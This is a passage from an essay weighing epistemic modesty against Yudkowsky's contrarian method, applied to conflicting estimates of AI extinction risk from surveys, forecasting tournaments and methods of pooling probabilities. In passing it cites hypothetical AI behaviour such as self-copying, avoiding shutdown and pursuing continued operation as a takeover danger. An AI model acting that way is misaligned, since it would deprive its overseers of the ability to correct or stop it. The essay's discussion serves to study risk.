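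Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) sets out Yudkowsky's three explanations for such failures. Sometimes the people making a decision would gain nothing by getting it right. Sometimes those who know the answer can't prove it to those who need it, because cranks are making equally confident claims. Sometimes a better arrangement would work only if many people switched to it together. Academic research can have this third problem. If researchers want citations and funders want prestige, a project that would save many lives but bring neither won't happen. One altruistic researcher can't fix this, because she still needs an altruistic funder.

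One of the book's examples is research on AI safety. Before 2015 very few academics worked on how to give advanced AI systems safe goals. A modest observer could have concluded that there was no useful work to do, because academics would otherwise have been doing it. Yudkowsky concluded that academia didn't reward the work, and many researchers have since taken it up. Even a commenter who defended modesty in reply to Lewis's essay credited the rationalists with "one big win (re. AI)", though with little else. But that win was in noticing a neglected subject, and we can't infer from it whether 5% or 95% is the better estimate of the danger.

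### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of a field he overruled is Japanese monetary policy. In the early 2010s he believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how he could know better than the bank's economists, and pointed to other possible causes of the slump, such as an ageing population. Yudkowsky answered that the bank's governors had little to gain from getting the policy right.

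Alexander illustrates the incentive with invented payoffs. A governor gets 10 points if the economy booms, whichever policy he chose. If it collapses, he gets 0 for keeping money tight, which other central bankers consider responsible, and −10 for printing more. Suppose printing gives a 70% chance of a boom and tight money gives 50%. The governor can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points from printing and 0.5 × 10 = 5 from tight money, so he chooses the policy that is worse for the country. An outsider who sees this can think the governors are wrong without assuming they are stupid.

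In 2013 the bank got a new governor and began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%, and he treats this as confirmation. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* disputes the figures. According to official data, real output had not been falling before 2013 except during the Great Recession, and the trend did not clearly change after 2013. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2% target for years. The critic still doesn't think the bank was wrong to print money. Scott Sumner, the economist whose arguments had persuaded Yudkowsky, believes the new policy helped, though he finds "trillions of dollars" excessive. So Yudkowsky may have been right about the policy, but the results are much weaker evidence for it than he suggests.

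The case also supports a smaller claim than it first seems to. Yudkowsky followed Sumner rather than working out his own monetary policy, and Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), he says that finding the right expert in an existing dispute is far easier than outdoing the experts, much as picking the winner of a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. Lewis's rule could have led to the same verdict, since a modest person may also prefer economists with good records to a committee with bad incentives. Similarly, someone with a high estimate of AI risk is often siding with some experts, such as Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving, against the median expert, rather than overruling everyone who knows about AI.

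Yudkowsky expects successes of this kind to be rare when they involve original work. He thinks a person might substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge of something at most twice in a lifetime, after years of effort. About once a year, someone might put together a better solution to a personal problem than the standard one. The only kind of success he expects to be frequent is picking a side among experts. He also warns that people who go looking for broken institutions will find them everywhere, and gives himself as an example. After physicists had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, he bet $25 at even odds that they would never find it, partly because he had read attacks on string theory and doubted the field. He lost that bet, and says he also lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

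### Whether modesty works as a general rule

Yudkowsky objects that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. A modest person is supposed to reason that most people who think their judgment is unusually good are mistaken, so she probably is too. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sleep. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually believe they're awake, so if you may consider only the fact that you think you're awake, you should be only 67% sure of it. You can be far surer than that because you have other evidence, even though a dreamer would fail to use such evidence properly. In the same way, he says, someone who has studied probability and practised correcting her own biases may take that into account, even though a crank could claim to have done the same.

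He adds that nobody is modest about everything. He once pointed out to a defender of modesty who didn't believe in God that most people do, and the man replied "just no". Yudkowsky asks why he may not give the same answer about physics. He does defer to particular people, including his colleague Anna Salamon, who listened to his reasons for a teaching project, still disagreed, and turned out to be right.

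The religious example works against anyone who goes by how many people hold a view, but Lewis doesn't. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounts the number of believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and he gives weight to the fact that better-informed people tend to be atheists. He doesn't go lower because some very capable thinkers are religious. This form of modesty lets you treat some people as much more competent than others, provided you scrutinize your own competence as closely as everyone else's.

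The argument about dreaming also carries over less well than it seems. People who are awake feel unmistakably awake, but being right about a disputed question feels much the same as being wrong. Alexander describes his father coming home from every time-share presentation convinced that he should buy. Each time, the family reminded him that everyone who bought had regretted it, and he eventually deferred to them, though he could find no flaw in the sales pitch. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people accomplishing great things. Alexander thinks this is the wrong test because modesty helps by preventing mistakes.

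Yudkowsky's method also relies on the person who wants to overrule a field to judge whether that field is inadequate. If her judgment is poor, she'll misjudge the field as well as the question. Alexander compares the advice to a finance book that tells readers to buy lots of stocks because they're great investors, but is mailed only to Warren Buffett. The advice is fine for Buffett, but anyone else who reads it needs a way to find out whether they invest as well as he does.

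The economist Robin Hanson calls *Inadequate Equilibria* "really two separate books". In *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017) he accepts that broken institutions give bad advice and that people can often do better by acting for themselves, for instance by buying index funds when advisers recommend active investment. But he argues that this doesn't show they can tell which of two disagreeing experts is right. To do that reliably, they would have to judge better than the experts in the dispute, not just be more rational than the average person. Hanson complains that Yudkowsky offers no data showing that people who know Bayes' rule or have trained against bias pick the right side more often. His best guess is that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates care more about the truth, but he notes that a great many sides in other disputes have believed the same about themselves.

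Lewis can't avoid such judgments either. He admits that deciding which experts a question belongs to, how independent they are and who selected them can become almost as involved as studying the question. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom he thanks for comments, wrote under the essay that working out who counts as a peer takes a lot of information and often means studying the subject itself. Shulman also thought that Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions are dysfunctional. For a reader facing conflicting estimates of AI risk, the difficulty of choosing experts weakens the third premise of the argument for deferring, because someone who can't judge the arguments at all will also struggle to judge whose opinion should replace her own.

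### The incentives behind the estimates

Machine-learning researchers build careers on papers, and companies pay them to make systems that work. Their careers don't depend on how accurately they estimate the probability of extinction. By Yudkowsky's standard, an outsider might therefore beat their consensus on this question, even though they have strong incentives to be right about how to train a model. But missing incentives make estimates careless, and careless estimates can be too high or too low. Researchers may prefer to think their work is harmless, or they may enjoy thinking it could change humanity's fate.

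Some evidence suggests that many AI experts don't know the arguments about AI risk. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as continuing to run. This fits the complaint that experts give low estimates because they haven't looked into the subject.

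In the much larger ESPAI survey, however, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The two findings can both be true, because knowing the vocabulary of AI safety is different from having thought about the effects of AI, and 5% is a convenient answer for people with no settled view. Field's correlation could also arise because people who are already worried go and read about safety. His result is a reason to trust low estimates from uninformed experts less, but neither survey shows how a typical researcher's estimate would change if she studied the arguments properly.

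Some of the laboratory researchers who published warnings in 2026 may know things that outsiders don't. Lewis would want to see whether other experts change their minds after hearing them out. The LEAP panel's 5% can't be used to check this, because its members gave their forecasts in May and June, before Hubinger and Irving wrote.

Superforecasters are much more like Yudkowsky's traders, since they earned their status through accuracy on questions with known answers. The charge of inadequacy applies to them only on questions whose outcome nobody can score, such as extinction by 2100. Reciprocal scoring rewards them for predicting their colleagues' forecasts, but even scoring them on the outcome would hardly have helped. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% gets a Brier score of 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% gets 0.0009, a difference too small for anyone to care about. Nobody will be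 left to reward if it doesn't. Superforecasters may still apply good habits from scored questions to this one, but they have no reward for doing so.

Rationalists have no better feedback on extinction than anyone else, and they have their own social incentives. Lewis complained of "agreement approaching fawning obeisance" toward a few leading figures in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. If a hundred people give high estimates because they read and admire Yudkowsky, their agreement adds little evidence beyond his own opinion. Yudkowsky argues that MIRI avoids academia's bad incentives because individual donors support it and its researchers needn't compete for journal publications. This frees them to work on unfashionable problems, but donors to an institute that warns about AI mostly believe the warning already, and a researcher there who came to think the risk was 1% would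 find it awkward to tell them.

Deciding that the machine-learning field is inadequate on this question gives a reader no reason for a high estimate, and she still needs arguments about AI to reach 50% or 95%. Suppose her own reading leaves her at a 10% chance of catastrophe, and experts would be reassuring 90% of the time if AI were safe but only 30% of the time if it were going to cause a catastrophe. Their reassurance should then cut her odds from 1:9 to 1:27, or a bit under 4%. If she thinks they would be equally reassuring either way, she should stay at 10%. Their reassurance could raise her estimate only if experts were more reassuring when the danger was real, and Lewis finds it hard to think of any field whose opinions run against the truth like that.

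In a 2023 essay on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Scott Alexander asked whether someone may disagree with its results. Earlier that year he had put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 33%, far above the median for either experts or superforecasters. Lewis would ask him how he is better than the superforecasters. Part of the answer is easy to check, since they expected slower AI progress than has since occurred. But when the organisers told superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about what such an AI would do, and neither he nor the superforecasters have a track record on that question.

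## How to combine estimates that disagree

A reader who doesn't want to defer entirely to one group can combine several estimates into one. For example, they could combine the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, the 3% that its AI experts gave, and the 25% from the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 questionnaire. This example is only illustrative, because the 25% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while the other two cover only extinction.

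### Three ways to average

The arithmetic mean of the three probabilities is about 9.5%, and the median, or middle estimate, is 3%. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by first converting the probabilities to odds, which here are 1 to 262, 1 to 32 and 1 to 3. The cube root of 262 × 32 × 3 is about 29, and odds of 1 to 29 are a probability of about 3.3%.

The arithmetic mean is so much higher because the 25% makes up nearly nine-tenths of the sum. The geometric mean of odds depends on the ratios between the estimates. The safety leaders' odds are about 11 times the experts', and the experts' are about 8 times the superforecasters', so the high and low estimates affect it about equally. If the superforecasters had answered 0.038%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall by half, to 1.6%. The median would stay at 3%.

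The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. Suppose one of the three groups has the right probability, the other two add no information, and you can't tell which is right. Each figure then has a one-third chance of being right, so your own probability should be their average, 9.5%. The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%.

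One reader of the essay objected that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth put it at 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean would be 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another reader simulated experts who followed the same evidence but stopped at different times. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities, so the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence, did better than the arithmetic mean.

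It has also done slightly better in practice. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, its average Brier score was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of method. The median also did well in the 2022 tournament, where it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But all these questions had known answers and many forecasters. With only three estimates, taking the median means adopting the experts' figure.

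All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which is wrong if the forecasters have separate evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) considers two experts who put a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, the geometric mean of their odds, about 17%, is a sensible compromise. But if each started at 50% and moved down because of different evidence, the combined evidence supports about 4%. The result also depends on the starting point. Two experts who each moved up from 10% to 25% on separate evidence would together justify 50%. The groups in the AI dispute have mostly seen the same systems and read the same arguments, so a figure between their estimates makes more sense.

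### What a track record changes

On the four AI tests with known results, the experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Suppose a reader initially thinks either group is equally likely to have the better model of AI. If the four results were independent, she could multiply the ratios and would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

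The four results aren't independent, because a group that expected slow progress would do badly on all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence of typical strength, the ratio is only about 2.8 to 1. But the choice of ratio makes little difference to the risk estimate. The weighted arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% at 2.8 to 1, and just under 3% at 65 to 1. She also can't use the results to decide how much weight to give the safety leaders' 25%, since the tournament didn't score them as a group.

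The tests measured how fast AI improves, which is only part of what would make it dangerous. The LEAP panel's forecasts give a rough check on how much the superforecasters' mistake about speed matters. Its median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress to 2030 is rapid as if it is slow. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, still below the experts' 3% and far below 25%. Even this probably corrects too much, since the superforecasters had already allowed for some chance of rapid progress. The multiplier also comes from a different group's forecasts of a different event, and it depends on the date. For a catastrophe by 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the probability rose more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Still, a mistake about speed may well explain only part of the gap.

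A longer track record wouldn't settle the remaining disagreement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster get the better Brier score. So we can't use scores to tell whether someone who says 0.38% should have said 0.01%. Scores could quickly show that someone often gives 25% to events that happen one time in 300, but only on questions that resolve.

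*In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* suggests another way to use differences in skill. Lewis imagines observers who all hold the right probability, then lose different amounts of knowledge and judgment overnight and wake up disagreeing. If those who kept the most judgment give lower estimates than the others, the right answer may be lower still. There is no such trend for AI risk, because accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk.

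### What the remaining disagreement is about

In a 2023 adversarial collaboration, people worried about AI and sceptics discussed their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

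Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of participants started 22.7 percentage points apart, and on average they expected the answer to bring them only 1.2 points closer. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence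 that would change one group's estimates often wouldn't change the other's.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Conditional Trees*. They asked eight superforecasters how various events would change their estimates of extinction from AI. They scored each question by how much its answer would tell a forecaster about extinction, as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from being told outright whether extinction would happen. A question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective scored 6.3%, while one about whether AI would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Eight people is a small sample, but these forecasters apparently saw progress in AI's abilities as almost no evidence about extinction. If others think the same way, correcting their forecasts of AI progress won't bring their risk estimates close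 to the safety leaders'.

The two sides in the adversarial collaboration gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, AI causing the population to fall by half, and very low human well-being. The estimates are closer partly because they cover more outcomes, but the groups also disagreed about timing. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

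Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. If the disagreement is about which starting assumptions are right, the case for the arithmetic mean is fairly strong. A reader who gives the worried group's assumptions a one-in-five chance of being right should put the risk at 4% or more, because a fifth of that group's 20% estimate is 4%.

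### How a pooled number can mislead

The table shows how the three averages change when someone counts a group twice, defines the event differently, or defers to the others before reporting an estimate.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.38%, 3%, 25% | 9.5% | 3.3% | 3% |
| Safety leaders counted twice: 0.38%, 3%, 25%, 25% | 13.3% | 5.7% | 14% |
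| Safety leaders' figure cut to extinction alone: 0.38%, 3%, 5% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Safety leaders defer before reporting: 0.38%, 3%, 9.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 3% |

It is easy to count a group twice by accident, for example by treating a second survey of safety researchers as new evidence when they had read the same books and talked to the same people as the first group. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that new evidence had appeared. But it also means that ten people who agree may have only one or two independent reasons between them.

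The 5% in the third row is a guess. One commenter on the collaboration's results thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and a fifth of 25% is 5%. The safety leaders might give a different ratio. With a ratio of one-fifth, the arithmetic mean falls by more than two-thirds, about the same drop as switching from the arithmetic mean to the median in the original example, so it's worth matching the definitions before arguing about which average to use.

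In the last row, the safety leaders have privately averaged their 25% with the other two figures and report only the result. An outsider who then averages the three published numbers counts the low estimates twice. The arithmetic mean falls from 9.5% to 4.3% without any new evidence about AI. The safety leaders would avoid this by publishing their original 25%, as *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* recommends.

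### Whether to act on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should use any of these probabilities, pooled or not. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a comparable history nor a reliable theory, so they rely on judgment, and averaging their estimates doesn't remove any bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the bias is upward, partly because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They also argue that a government must be able to explain why it is restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do so by citing a forecaster's hunch.

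They would prefer that anyone who does use a number use the superforecasters', because forecasting experts had outperformed domain experts in earlier research. The AI results published a year later weaken the case for their preference. They also oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and this prediction about the effect of restrictions has no track record either.

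Katja Grace of AI Impacts answers the same kind of objection by noting that policy already depends on guesses. Whether governments rush a technology or regulate it, they have to guess how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of decision-makers, though she would treat them as a reason to study the problem urgently rather than act on the exact figures. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress well. Those track records are much less useful for judging forecasts of extinction than forecasts of AI progress.

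A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes what a person may believe from what a government may act on. Its author is worried about AI but has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor. Courts exclude even informative rumours about a defendant, and science is similarly cautious. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. The author fears that looser standards of evidence would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI regulation, but also thinks AI is moving so fast that the usual standards could get people killed. The author proposes building a scientific consensus much faster, using experiments on current AI systems.

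Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. If a die has one starred face, two blank faces and three you haven't seen, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3, but it could be as low as 1 in 6 or as high as 4 in 6. Similarly, an expert who estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe could have solid evidence on both sides or hardly any. Lohn concedes that the extra answers would also be guesses, and that different ways of combining them can give very different results.

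Some decisions are the same whichever estimate is right. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Even the superforecasters' estimate, a 0.38% chance of killing about 8.2 billion people, amounts to 31 million expected deaths. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save about 3 million lives on average, so it would be worth adopting even if it did harm equivalent to one million deaths. If the harm were equivalent to 10 million deaths, perhaps because the measure delayed medical advances, it would not be worth adopting on the superforecasters' estimate, but it would be on the experts' 3%, which implies about 25 million lives saved. The choice of estimate therefore matters most for measures with large downsides, such as a long halt to AI development.

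Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely God is to exist. The comparison is weaker here because the calculation counts only people alive today and 0.38% is about 1 in 260. But if the true risk is one in a million, the calculation overstates the benefit by a factor of almost 4,000.

People who act alone on their own estimates face another problem. Suppose ten well-meaning people could each take an irreversible step that would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, and sensible bidders lower their bids to allow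 for it. A safety researcher considering drastic action because she puts the risk at 50% should make a similar allowance. So should a company that puts the risk at 0.1%, because if several companies could build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first.
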